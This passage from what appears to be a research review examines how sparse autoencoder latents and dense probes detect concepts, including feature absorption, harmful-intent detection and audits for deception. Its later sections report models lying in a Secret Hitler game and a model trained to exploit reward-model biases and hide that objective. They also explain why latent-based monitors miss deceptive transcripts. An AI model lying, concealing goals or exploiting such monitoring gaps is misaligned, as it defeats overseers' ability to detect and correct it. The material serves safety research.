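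Zhang and colleagues use a version of the test without ablation. They count a latent as absorbing the letter on a token if its contribution along the probe direction is at least 40% of the activation vector's, again with a minimum cosine of 0.025. This test works at any layer and needs no spelling prompt, but it doesn't show that the model uses the direction. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the same 40% rule to letters and to families of concepts.

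Both teams calculate the absorption rate by dividing the number of absorbed tokens by the number that the probe classifies correctly. Zhang and colleagues found absorption rates of 22–32% in Top-K SAEs with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 20–40. The rate was at most 2.4% in Top-K SAEs with an L0 of 160 or more, and at most 7.8% in ReLU SAEs. They also measured the share of a letter's tokens on which a specific latent fires and no general one does. This simpler measure needs labels but no probe, and its correlation with the probe-based rate was 0.975 across the Top-K SAEs.

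### What fires instead

In the usual account of absorption, a specific concept lies inside a general one, as "short" lies inside "starts with S". Zhang and colleagues tested this on 7,067 absorbing latents from 31 SAEs. They counted one latent as inside another if at least 70% of the tokens that activate the first also activate the second. None of the 7,067 was inside its general latent, and in 99.99% of cases neither latent was inside the other.

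On its own, this is weaker evidence against the parent–child picture than it seems. When absorption is complete, the two latents never fire together, so the specific latent can't appear as a child of the general one, even if its concept is a special case of the general concept. For example, the latent for "short" would fail the same test on any token where it has replaced the "starts with S" latent, even though the word "short" starts with S.

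About half of the tokens that absorbing latents fire on don't start with the letter. This is better evidence than where the general latent fires, because it concerns the concept itself. Many absorbing latents respond to a word and its translations, such as "home", "hogar", "hjem" and "zuhause", or "love", "Liebe", "aime" and "amor". Such a latent can absorb a letter on words that start with that letter, but its meaning is unrelated to the letter.

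The largest single case comes from a Top-K SAE with about 4,000 latents and an L0 of 40. Its general latent for S, number 3477, has a recall of 0.77 and a precision of 0.76, and misses 682 of the test tokens that start with S. Other latents absorb 486 of these, including 306 absorbed by latent 2108, which responds to the letters "st" anywhere in a token. Latent 2108 fires on 4,379 tokens, including "stal", "stasis" and "STOR", but also "estanding", "isStatic" and "RestController", and only 56% of them start with S. Tokens that start with S and tokens that contain "st" overlap, but neither group is a subset of the other. For tokens in both groups, the SAE uses the "st" latent.

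S is an extreme case in this SAE, with absorption affecting roughly 16% of S tokens, compared with 4% over all letters. Latent 2108 is also unusual in absorbing so many tokens by itself. In the Top-K SAE with 65,000 latents and the same L0, a letter has about 79 absorbing latents on average, and 26 of them are needed to cover half of the absorbed tokens. Each accounts for only about 1% of the general latent's misses, so adding one of them to the detector would barely improve recall.

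These results leave the training-loss explanation of absorption intact, but they show that the absorbing concept doesn't have to be a subcategory, so the gaps are harder to predict. A user worried about a "dog" latent could test it on a list of breeds, but if any overlapping concept can absorb "dog", the latent might also miss dogs in texts about sheep farming or airport security.

Zhang and colleagues' evidence is limited to isolated tokens and a single task, spelling, where words overlap with letters in arbitrary ways. Absorption among topics or behaviours may follow categories more closely. Zhang and colleagues also set their thresholds by hand and only partly checked how much these matter.

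### Why the absorbed share ranges from 19% to 71%

Zhang and colleagues report that absorption explains 50–71% of misses in Top-K SAEs with 16,000 or 65,000 latents and an L0 of at most 80, but only 19% of misses overall.

Part of the gap comes from the choice of SAEs. The overall figure includes ReLU SAEs and SAEs with a high L0, where absorption is rare.

The other part comes from the choice of latent. For the 50–71%, the researchers chose general latents by how well their encoder directions match the letter's probe. For the 19%, they used the letter's "node", the narrowest latent that fires on at least 70% of the letter's tokens. A latent that loses more than 30% of a letter to absorption can't be its node, so this choice excludes the worst cases.

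A node also misses few tokens, and those tend to be difficult. In the most common kind of case, it detects a median of 97% of the letter's tokens. The dense probe correctly classifies only 36% of the tokens that the node misses. A miss counts as absorption only if the probe is right, so nearly two thirds of these misses can't count.

The share of misses caused by absorption depends on how the user picks the latent. In a wide, sparse Top-K SAE, a user who picks the latent closest to the concept's direction should expect absorption to cause most of the misses. Picking a latent for its broad coverage gives fewer misses, mostly with other causes, but many more false positives. In the common case just described, the latent fires on 2.7 times as many tokens as start with the letter.

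Neither figure covers JumpReLU SAEs such as those in Gemma Scope. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in them, but their rate is a share of tokens, so it doesn't show what share of the misses absorption explains.

### Misses that no other latent takes over

A high miss rate is weak evidence of absorption. Across the 36 SAEs, the correlation between the miss rate of a letter's general latent and its absorption rate was only 0.15. The correlation was 0.95 when Zhang and colleagues counted only the misses on which another latent rich in that letter fired.

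The difference comes mainly from ReLU SAEs with an L0 below about 50. Their best candidate latents for a letter fire on only 9–70% of its tokens, and no other latent associated with the letter fires on most of the rest. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these SAEs never learned the letter, rather than representing it in another latent.

Missing latents may be common. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained four types of SAE on synthetic data in which a few features are common and most are rare. All four explained 71% of the variance, which many researchers would accept. But the Top-K SAE recovered only 43% of the true features, and the other three recovered 7–9%, mainly the most active ones. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that a given concept has a latent.

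In other cases the language model itself represents the concept weakly. The general latents for B and M miss many Indonesian verbs with the prefixes "ber-" and "meN-". Even among those that the dense probe classifies correctly, other latents absorb the letter in only 1 of 84 "ber-" verbs and 6 of 243 "meN-" verbs. Zhang and colleagues attribute the misses to a weak first-letter signal that a trained probe can still detect but the latent can't. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso deliberately produced a similar effect by making the strength of each feature vary widely. F1 fell for every SAE design because weak instances became hard to distinguish from the interference of other features.

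The latent's pre-activation, its value before the SAE applies ReLU or the Top-K rule, can help identify such cases. *Beyond a Bag of Features* examines this value for latents that fire on a noun but not when an adjective comes before it. Among those that had been active at earlier layers, many in the Gemma SAEs had values near zero at the noun, while nearly all in Mistral-7B had clearly negative ones. Weak encoding would produce a value near zero. A clearly negative value means that something in the activation vector is lowering the latent's pre-activation.

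Competition under the Top-K rule is another possible cause. Zhang and colleagues looked for it on tokens where a specific latent fired and the general one didn't. With k = 20, the general latent's pre-activation was positive on 85–96% of these tokens, compared with 2–12% for a random latent. Unlike in the two-feature example, the general latent here still detects the letter but ranks too low to be in the top k.

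The general latent narrowly missed the top k only at k = 20. With k of 80 or more, its median rank was between 500 and 2,900, so allowing a few more active latents would not make it active. In these cases, absorption often happens through competition. Competition is a separate cause only if none of the k active latents adds the concept's direction.

Finally, the label may be wrong, as with the latent labelled as web development that responded only to code in Dart. Labels for letter latents are often slightly wrong too. The node matched the letter in only 5% of the combinations of SAE and letter. Most nodes respond to something like "the letter near the start", so the B node also fires on "getBean" and "listBox". This error mostly creates false positives, but it shows that an inaccurate label can pass a test. For one B latent, a language model's description scored 0.93 on a sample of held-out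 tokens but only 0.55 (F1) on the whole vocabulary.

### How to sort a miss

These findings suggest a series of checks for any input that contains the concept but doesn't activate the latent. The thresholds come from the first-letter studies, and other concepts may need different ones.

| Check | Result | Cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compare the input with the latent's activating examples, including weak ones | The examples share something narrower than the label, and the input lacks it | Wrong label |
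| Score the input with a dense probe | The score is negative, or far below the usual score for the concept | Weak encoding by the model |
| Search the SAE for the latents that best detect the concept | None of them covers the concept, alone or in a small group | No latent for the concept |
| Add latents to a sparse probe one at a time | Another latent raises F1 by more than 0.03 and fires on the input | Split concept |
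| Measure how much of the probe direction each active latent adds | One latent, or a few together, add at least 40% of what the activation vector contains | Absorption |
| In a Top-K SAE, read the latent's pre-activation | It is positive, but k others are larger and none adds the concept's direction | Top-K competition |

In the first check, absorption can look like a wrong label, because the label "dog" will seem too broad for a latent that has lost many breeds to other latents. The decoder direction helps to tell the two apart, because after absorption the latent still has the direction of the broad concept, whereas the Dart latent presumably adds a direction for Dart.

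In the second check, the probe's score matters more than its classification, because the probe classified many of the Indonesian verbs correctly. A low score isn't conclusive either, because the probe may have been trained on too few examples of that kind.

The line between a split concept and absorption is partly conventional. Latent 2108 fires in place of the general latent on about a tenth of all S tokens. If more of the other tokens it fires on started with S, adding it would raise F1 further, and the same 306 tokens could count as detected by a second general latent. Chanin and colleagues report that any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 separates the two cases well in their data. For a user, the practical difference is whether a search for the concept would have found the second latent.

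All six checks can also fail to identify the cause of a miss. For example, the concept's direction may be in the reconstruction error, or spread across many latents that each contribute a little of it.

Few published misses have been checked in these ways. In Anthropic's 2024 test, the brain-science latent missed axon growth, possibly because its label was too broad, the concept was split across latents, or absorption occurred. Where Karne's latents missed a meaning in Serbian, Serbian-specific latents might have fired instead, or the model might represent that meaning more weakly in Serbian. Running a dense probe on the missed texts would be the easiest way to start distinguishing these explanations.

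## What sparse probes miss and dense probes keep

A dense probe trained on the same activation vectors has no gap like the absorbing latent's. In the two-feature example, a probe whose direction is f₀ gives these scores:

on the zero vector: f₀ · 0 = 0

on f₀: f₀ · f₀ = 1

on f₀ + f₁: f₀ · (f₀ + f₁) = 1 + 0 = 1

The specific feature doesn't change the score, so a threshold of 0.5 classifies every input correctly. The absorbing latent gives 0 on the third input because its encoder direction subtracts f₁, which lowers the SAE's training loss. Training a probe doesn't favor this subtraction, because the probe's loss falls when it separates inputs that have the concept from inputs that don't. The probe can work even if the features aren't at right angles. If the cosine between them is c, the third score is 1 + c, which is above the threshold when c is above −0.5.

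A dense probe can also work when its training data doesn't include the specific feature. Suppose every positive training example is plain f₀. Logistic regression with the usual penalty on squared weights builds its direction out of the training vectors, so that direction is a multiple of f₀, and the probe scores f₀ + f₁ exactly as high as f₀. A sparse probe trained on the same examples would give no weight to the specific latent, which never fires in training, and would then miss every later input that has both features. This could matter in several of the studies below, which test probes on new kinds of input.

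A linear probe that uses both latents can again be perfect, because z₀ + 0.71 z₁ equals 1 on both kinds of input. Absorption removes no information from the full set of latents, but it hurts detectors that use only some of them.

### What more latents buy

The two-feature case needs only one extra latent, but real concepts can lose inputs to many. Suppose the general latent catches 80% of a concept's inputs, and 50 specific latents share the missing 20% evenly, at 0.4% each. A detector that uses the general latent and k − 1 specific ones, and counts any firing as a detection, has

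recall = 0.80 + 0.004 (k − 1)

Recall is 81.6% at k = 5 and 87.6% at k = 20, and it reaches 100% only at k = 51. The assumption of an even split is fairly close to the spelling data, where 26 of about 79 absorbing latents cover half of a letter's absorbed tokens. With that coverage, recall would be 90% at k = 27, compared with 90.4% from the formula.

The extra latents also add false positives if they fire on inputs that don't contain the concept. The table assumes that the general latent is never wrong and that no two latents fire on the same input.

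| k | Recall | Precision, F1 if half of each specific latent's firings are correct | Precision, F1 if a quarter are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80.0% | 100%, 0.889 | 100%, 0.889 |
| 5 | 81.6% | 98.1%, 0.891 | 94.4%, 0.876 |
| 20 | 87.6% | 92.0%, 0.898 | 79.3%, 0.833 |
| 51 | 100% | 83.3%, 0.909 | 62.5%, 0.769 |

An extra latent raises F1 only if the share of its new firings that are correct is more than half the current F1 (44% here). In the spelling data, about half of the tokens that activate absorbing latents start with the letter, so adding these latents would barely raise F1. Even a specific latent that was never wrong would raise it by less than 0.003. Someone who adds latents until F1 stops improving noticeably would stop at the first one and still miss a fifth of the concept.

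A trained k-sparse probe can do somewhat better than this any-firing rule because it weights its latents. It can give less weight to a latent that is often wrong, or use another to cancel that latent's errors. But selecting the right latents requires examples of each specific kind.

### Reading an AUROC

Most of the comparisons below report AUROC (or AUC), the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing has 0.5. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is convenient for comparing methods but a poor guide to how many positives a detector will miss in use.

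*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, reports a dense probe for falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe detected 56.8% of the positive cases when its threshold was set to raise false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and only 18.9% when it was set for 1%. The dense probes that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained on synthetic data had a mean AUROC of 0.9999 but still missed about 3% of the instances at thresholds chosen for the best F1.

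When a dense probe misses an input, it still gives it a score, so a user who can tolerate more false alarms can recover it by lowering the threshold. A latent gives a missed input zero, the same as thousands of unrelated inputs, so no threshold can separate it from them. This limits the latent's AUROC. If the latent fires on a share r of the positives and never on a negative, its AUROC is r + (1 − r)/2, because the missed positives tie with all the negatives. The general latent in the example, with a recall of 80%, would have an AUROC of 0.9, which looks respectable even though the missed fifth of the positives can't be recovered.

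### Harmful intent in user prompts

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared SAE probes with dense probes on a safety task, detecting user prompts with harmful intent. A prompt counted as harmful even if a jailbreak had stopped the model from refusing it. The team expected SAE probes to do well on unfamiliar data, because a probe built on a few meaningful latents should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns than one with thousands of free weights.

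The experiment used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, the chat version of a Google model. The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca. The shifted test set combined harmful requests from AdvBench, harmless prompts that look toxic, and an internal set of chat data. Some harmful prompts included jailbreak text, with four kinds in training and two different kinds in the shifted set. Other prompts contained a harmful request inside a harmless task. In training, the task was to count the request's words or to ignore it as one item in a list. In the shifted set, it was to repeat the request in capitals or find synonyms for its key words. There were 4,046 training prompts, 1,014 validation prompts and 3,850 shifted ones.

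The dense probe was close to perfect on all three sets. The best single latent was much worse and could not fit even the training data. Probes with more latents caught up on familiar prompts, mostly at k = 5 according to the results, though the summary gives around k = 20 for a good fit to the training data. On the shifted prompts, the k-sparse probes did distinctly worse than the dense probe, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Two ways of choosing the latents gave similar results.

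Smith and colleagues suspected that their SAEs were at a disadvantage because the original Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model had been trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, without any of the model's own replies. Fine-tuning them on real chats improved the single-latent probes considerably, and in some cases the best one came close to the dense probe on shifted data, but overall it closed only about half the gap. Retraining from scratch on chats did no better, and neither did adding the probe's own training prompts to the fine-tuning data. The gain from chat data suggests that some of the original shortfall came from latents that the SAE had never learned, since changing the training text doesn't stop the training objective from favoring absorption.

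The team then trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation vector instead of on the latents. The table shows how much worse this probe performed than the dense one.

| | Training prompts | Held-out prompts of the same kinds | Shifted prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense probe, AUROC | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Loss on the reconstruction, original SAE | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
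| Loss on the reconstruction, fine-tuned SAE | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

Absorption can't explain the loss of 0.048, because an absorbing latent still adds the general concept's direction to the reconstruction, where a linear probe can find it. The active latents must have omitted some information or supplied it inaccurately, leaving it in the reconstruction error. If the loss is in AUROC, as the other scores are, the original SAE increased the share of pairs the detector ranks wrongly from about one in 1,000 to about one in 20.

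On familiar prompts, by contrast, the same table shows that the reconstruction kept almost everything the dense probe needed, yet no single latent could fit the data. The information was in the SAE's output but spread over several latents. Absorption and feature splitting both spread a concept this way, but the same would happen if harmful intent were a combination of simpler concepts. Smith and colleagues considered this last possibility, along with missing latents, badly learned ones, and latents for accidental patterns that are as easy to use as the real signal, and guessed that several of these contributed. They named absorption among the known flaws of SAEs but did not test for it here.

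The AUROC of 0.999 also calls for some caution, because results on unseen prompts depend heavily on which prompts are unseen. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) cites work by Fomin in which classifiers of malicious prompts lost 8–16 points of AUC when tested on a dataset left out of training. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a classifier on the raw activations of Llama 3.1 8B averaged about 82% accuracy on left-out datasets. On HarmBench, which was part of the DeepMind team's training data, it scored 43% or 65% depending on which token it read. Those scores are equivalent to recall, because HarmBench is a set of harmful requests. SAE features in the same study also picked up shortcuts specific to each dataset, so using them did not avoid the problem.

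Smith and colleagues had used SAEs to remove some of these shortcuts. One latent seemed to respond to question marks, and it was among the best at separating the two training sets because only the harmless set contained questions. They cleaned the data before training either kind of probe, which probably helped the dense probe as well.

### A hundred and thirteen datasets

A single task might happen to suit dense probes, so Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE probes with dense probes on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page, whether a tweet is happy, or whether one sentence follows from another. They used the activation vector at the last token of each text, mostly from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. The SAE probes were logistic regressions on 16 or 128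 latents. The baselines were five standard classifiers on the raw activations, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks.

The comparison imitates someone who tries every available method on each task, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and measures it on test data. The researchers did this once with only the baselines and once with SAE probes added. If SAE probes have a real advantage on some tasks, adding them should raise the average test score.

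With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected little there, so they went on to four harder conditions:

| Condition | What they varied | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
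| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | SAE probe no better than logistic regression |
| Changed inputs | Eight tasks with translated, reworded or otherwise altered texts | SAE probes often worse than logistic regression |

The last two conditions were direct contests between one SAE probe and logistic regression, because the validation data no longer resembled the test data.

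In one of the altered tasks, latent 122774 in an SAE with 131,000 latents detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French translations. A latent with no false alarms would score 0.64 if it fired on only 28% of the positives. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English and inactive on the French. They had also suspected that the SAE probe relied on irrelevant latents, but removing those raised its AUC by just 0.024. The study didn't look at what fired instead, so a latent for the French phrase may have absorbed the concept, or latent 122774 may only ever have detected the English phrase.

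Kantamneni and colleagues rank latents by the difference between their average activations on positive and negative examples, which would also make absorption hard to overcome. In a balanced training set of 1,024, each of the 50 specific latents from the calculation above fires on about two of the 512 positives, at a strength of 1.41. Its average difference is therefore about 0.006, compared with 0.8 for the general latent. An unrelated latent that fires at the same strength on 1% of all texts would typically show a difference of about 0.007 by chance. In an SAE with 131,000 latents, enough unrelated latents of this kind could outrank the specific ones to fill the remaining places, even at k = 128.

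Dense probes learn from whatever labels they are given, including wrong ones, a weakness that latents don't share. CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, has many wrong labels. A majority vote of three language models differed from a quarter of them. One latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical text. On the examples whose labels were probably wrong, it beat a probe on 128 latents, which beat logistic regression on the raw activations by a wide margin. Over the whole test set, however, the three had about the same accuracy.

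### Pooling over a whole prompt

A detector that reads every token has more chances to catch a concept than one that reads only the last. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, describes 2024 experiments at Anthropic on detecting prompts related to biological weapons. The classifiers could use all the latents of an SAE. The experiments compared reading the latents at the last token with max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. On synthetic prompts, max-pooled latents did as well as the raw activations or slightly better. On a set labelled "human", max-pooling didn't help, and with the larger SAE the raw activations were slightly ahead.

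The most favourable result for SAEs came from synthetic prompts translated into other languages and encodings, including Korean, Hebrew and base64, where the SAE classifier had an AUC of 0.96 and the raw-activation classifier 0.90. The SAE's training run heavily oversampled biology text, and the team presented all of these results as preliminary. The translation result still conflicts with the "living room" result. A classifier that can use every latent may find some that work across languages, whereas someone using a single latent depends on which languages that latent covers.

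Kantamneni and colleagues traced part of the SAE probes' advantage under max-pooling to a weak dense baseline. Max-pooling suits latents, which are each supposed to mean something, but it suits raw activations badly because their individual entries don't. They repeated the comparison on 60 of their datasets. SAE probes won 2.2% of the time when limited to the last token and 19.6% with max-pooling. When the researchers switched the dense side to a probe that learns how much weight to give each token, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

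They raise the same objection to *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025), in which classifiers trained on all latents, pooled over tokens, beat classifiers trained on the model's activations at a single token. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns against treating pooling as the whole explanation, because the positive and negative studies also differ in how they select latents, which classifier they train and what they compare it with, so their results needn't conflict.

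Pooling helps dense directions as well. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) measured how far tokens lie along a concept's direction. In one image dataset, even at the best layer, only about 40% of the tokens labelled with a concept scored above the 98th percentile of the other tokens. But most images containing the concept had at least one token that did. Using only the strongest tokens improved F1 by up to 14 points over other ways of detecting concepts. So many token-level misses are harmless when the question is about a whole passage. But pooling doesn't help when a latent misses a whole subtype of a concept and every instance in the passage is of that subtype.

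### Which latent, and who chose it

Someone who searches a public directory for a concept picks a latent by its label. For most of the probes above, the latents were picked with labelled examples instead, and the difference is large. *AxBench* (2025) tests methods on passages written to contain or lack 500 concepts, which it takes from the labels of SAE latents. Five supervised methods, including a dense probe and the difference between average activations on passages with and without the concept, significantly outperformed the latent that supplied the label, even though that latent should be a natural detector for the concept.

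*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives AUROCs for Gemma 2 2B. The latent whose label defines the concept scored 0.755 on average. Choosing whichever latent worked best on 144 labelled texts raised this to 0.911, which removed more than half of the shortfall from a perfect score without changing the SAE. The gain could come from replacing latents that had lost much of their concept to absorption, or from replacing latents with inaccurate labels. Kantamneni and colleagues found an inaccurately labelled latent that detects Italian places with an AUC of 0.989. Its automatic label describes the names of researchers, so someone searching the labels for "Italy" would not find it.

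A small set of example sentences can be enough to build a better concept detector than the latent whose label defined the concept. In *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), an AI agent wrote 25 sentences for each of ten AxBench concepts, in closely matched pairs with and without the concept. The difference between the average activations for sentences with and without the concept gave a direction that detected it better than the latent did.

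Fewer comparisons cover deception. Smith and colleagues mention that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, also found linear probes better than SAE probes. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on 1,000 examples of lies and tested them on four other kinds of lie, using either the activations of Gemma 2 27B or all 131,000 latents of an SAE. Neither version transferred well. Logistic regression had AUROCs from 0.35 to 0.67 on the activations and from 0.31 to 0.67 on the latents. Its average recall at the default threshold was 45% on the activations and 35% on the latents. With rankings this close to chance, that difference may reflect where the threshold fell more than any effect of the SAE.

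Moustafa and colleagues also trained and tested probes on the same kind of lie, using the model's activations after a follow-up question. Those probes did much better, and the AUROCs for activations and latents never differed by more than 0.03. The AUROCs would probably be close even with heavy absorption, because a probe on all latents includes the ones that absorbed the concept. This result therefore doesn't show that a detector using only one latent is reliable.

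### What the comparisons test

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected to Smith and colleagues' conclusions. He argued that their results don't test whether SAEs represent concepts crisply or completely. Even a perfect SAE, with an understandable latent for everything in the activations, might not give sparse probes that generalise much better than dense ones. In his view, the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which could be false however good the SAE is. He would consider the test fairer if a person chose the latents available to the probe by reading their labels.

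The DeepMind team replied that they would have accepted a small deficit, but that a large gap suggests the SAE failed to find the right concept, either because the model doesn't represent harmful intent as a single concept or because the SAE is poor. They added that this study was only one of several failed applications and known defects that had made them lose confidence.

Marks is right that a failed sparse probe doesn't show which part of an SAE is defective, or whether any part is. His objection has less force against the narrower conclusion that matters for detection. If the best latent for harmful intent can't fit even the training examples, its failure to activate is weak evidence that a prompt is harmless, whatever the reason for the poor fit. The same would be true of a perfect SAE that had no single latent for harmful intent.

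A second defence of SAEs accepts the negative results but limits their scope. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tasks in which the concept is an input from tasks in which it is an output. In "Does this text mention dogs?", the concept is an input, and SAEs have done worse than simpler methods on tasks of this kind. In "Which concepts predict how many people click on a headline?", the concepts are the output, and a dense probe can't answer the question because someone would have to name the concepts first. The original title ended with "Not to Act on Known Concepts", which Peng and colleagues dropped from the later conference version.

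The distinction between discovery and detection fits both the evidence and the arithmetic of recall well. A latent that fires on 60% of headlines about protests can still reveal that protests attract readers, because the pattern shows up in those headlines. The same latent would fail as a filter meant to find every headline about protests, since it would miss the other 40%. But detection often follows discovery. A person who discovers a concept through a latent may keep using that latent to check where the concept occurs, and then its recall matters again.

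Peng and colleagues attribute the failures on known concepts to lost information, because a reconstruction contains less information than the original vector. This explains DeepMind's figure of 0.048. It doesn't explain why a latent can miss its concept when the reconstruction is perfect, as in the two-feature example, or why the single latents failed on familiar prompts where almost nothing was lost.

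### How much of the gap is absorption

None of these comparisons between SAE and dense classifiers isolates absorption. They count each detector's errors without checking whether another latent supplied the missing direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic benchmark doesn't isolate it either, because its features also overlap and correlate in other ways.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) provides indirect evidence of what sparse probes miss. On the 113 tasks, using a Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents, average accuracy was 0.763 with one latent and 0.800 with five. Changing the random seed moved these scores by only 0.001–0.002, too little to explain the gain. In the calculation with 50 specific latents, going from one to five adds 1.6 points of recall, or 0.8 points of accuracy on balanced data. The observed gain is more than four times as large. Either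 a few latents absorb much more than their even share, or the concept never corresponded to one latent, which seems likelier for tasks like front-page headlines. On a smaller collection of five datasets, Chanin found a rise from 0.722 to 0.852, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the concepts tested.

Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs with a higher L0 made better probes, while width mattered little. Absorption and reconstruction error both fall as L0 rises, so either could explain the result. They also compared eight SAE designs, including one intended to reduce absorption. The newer designs were at most slightly better, and the difference was not statistically significant. If absorption caused most of the shortfall on these tasks, the designs should have differed more clearly, although the main comparison used 16 latents, enough to compensate for some absorption.

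Absorption has been measured directly only for narrower concepts, in the first-letter tests of Chanin and colleagues and later versions of those tests. *Feature Hedging* (2025) uses such a test and separately measures the accuracy of the best single latent. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* excludes any letter whose dense probe has an F1 of 0.6 or less, since a poor probe can't show that the information was there.

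Smith and colleagues had a nearly perfect dense probe for harmful intent, sparse probes that missed some harmful prompts, and the SAE's reconstruction of each prompt's activations. That is most of what one would need to measure, for each harmful prompt the best latent missed, how much of the dense probe's direction the other active latents supplied.

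## Audits that search for deception and other dangerous traits

An audit looks for dangerous traits in the model itself, such as lying, cheating on a task or behaving differently during a test, whereas the harmful-intent experiments examined what users wrote. Auditors may have hundreds of thousands of transcripts of the model at work, far too many to read, and they can use latents to choose which ones to open.

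### The steps of an audit

| Step | What the auditors do | How a deceptive transcript can drop out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose latents | Search the labels for words such as "deception", or look for latents that separate paired examples | The latent that would have fired isn't on the list |
| Run them | Record the activation of each chosen latent on every token | Every latent on the list stays off, because of absorption or for another reason |
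| Flag | Keep the transcripts on which a latent exceeds a threshold | A latent fires, but too weakly |
| Read | Sort the flagged transcripts, discard harmless ones and examine the rest | A reader mistakes deception for something harmless |

Each step works only on the transcripts the previous step passed along, so the number of deceptive ones can't rise. Suppose 200 of 100,000 transcripts contain deception (these counts are invented). The latents flag 120 of the 200, along with 998 harmless ones (1%). Readers then recognise 95% of the deceptive transcripts they see and discard 98% of the harmless ones. They finish with 114 real cases and about 20 false alarms.

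Reading the flagged transcripts raises precision from 11% to 85%. Recall falls from 60% to 57%, and even perfect readers couldn't raise it above 60%, because nobody reads the 80 deceptive transcripts that the latents missed. Nor can anyone infer those 80 from the final tally. If the latents had flagged only 20 deceptive transcripts, the readers would have ended up with 19 real cases and 20 false alarms, and might well have concluded that the model rarely deceives.

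Absorption can cause a miss at both of the first two steps. The general "deception" latent is off, and the specific latent that fired in its place may have a label that nobody searching for deception would choose, just as the label of latent 1085 mentions the word "short" and not the letter S. To find such a case, auditors have to read transcripts that no latent flagged, or select transcripts by some other method.

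### Raising suspicion and clearing a model

How much these misses matter depends on what the auditors want to conclude. If they use latents to raise suspicion, they can tolerate many misses. A list of latents that flags only 10% of the deceptive transcripts still turns up 20 of the 200, and one convincing case is enough to start an investigation. In this use, the main drawback of a poor detector is the time auditors spend on false alarms.

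An audit that clears a model, by contrast, relies on the transcripts that no latent flagged. With the same 10% recall, those would include 180 deceptive transcripts.

Checking more transcripts may not help, because a model might deceive in one characteristic way, such as overstating how thoroughly it tested its code. If a specific latent has absorbed deception in that situation, the general deception latent could stay inactive in all 200 transcripts.

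In the best-known successful use of latents in an audit, they helped raise suspicion about a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it was trained. Three uncovered the objective, using techniques that included SAEs, behavioural attacks and analysis of the training data. The fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not.

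This is a real achievement, since the teams had no description of what they were looking for. The task also suited latents, because a latent only had to provide a lead that the successful teams could check against the model's behaviour and its training data. But all four teams investigated the same model, and it did have a hidden objective, so the game doesn't show how often such a team would miss a different objective, or how confident it should be in a model after finding nothing.

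### A game that rewards lying

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of latents labelled "deception". The test adapts Secret Hitler, a party game in which players belong to hidden factions. The model receives a scripted history of five rounds and enters the sixth as the secret leader of the Fascists, with most players nominating it for president. Two players ask it whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but nobody enforces them, and the new president can pardon offenders. If the other players elect the model, the Fascists win immediately.

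All 38 models that the researchers tested lied at least once. Even a model that rarely lies could do so, since each model had between 2 and 30 trials, and one that lied 10% of the time would have a 96% chance of lying at least once in 30. Many models lied much more often than that. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 lied in every trial, while Grok 3 had the lowest rate, with 2 lies in 10 trials. Models also lied in versions of the test without political language, including one about snails and slugs.

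The prompt tells the model to play ruthlessly to win, and DeLeeuw and colleagues accept that this prevents any claim about spontaneous lying. This matters less for testing a detector, which mainly requires unambiguous lies.

The figure of 38 models applies only to the lying. The SAE experiments covered a few open models, and each experiment asked a different question:

| Question | Model | Latents |
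| --- | --- | --- |
| Do deception latents fire during lies? | Gemma 2 | Gemma Scope latents found by searching labels |
| Does changing deception latents stop the lies? | Llama 3.3 70B | More than 100 latents chosen by hand |
| Do latents separate responses to insider-trading prompts? | Llama 8B and 70B | All latents in two SAEs with about 65,000 each |

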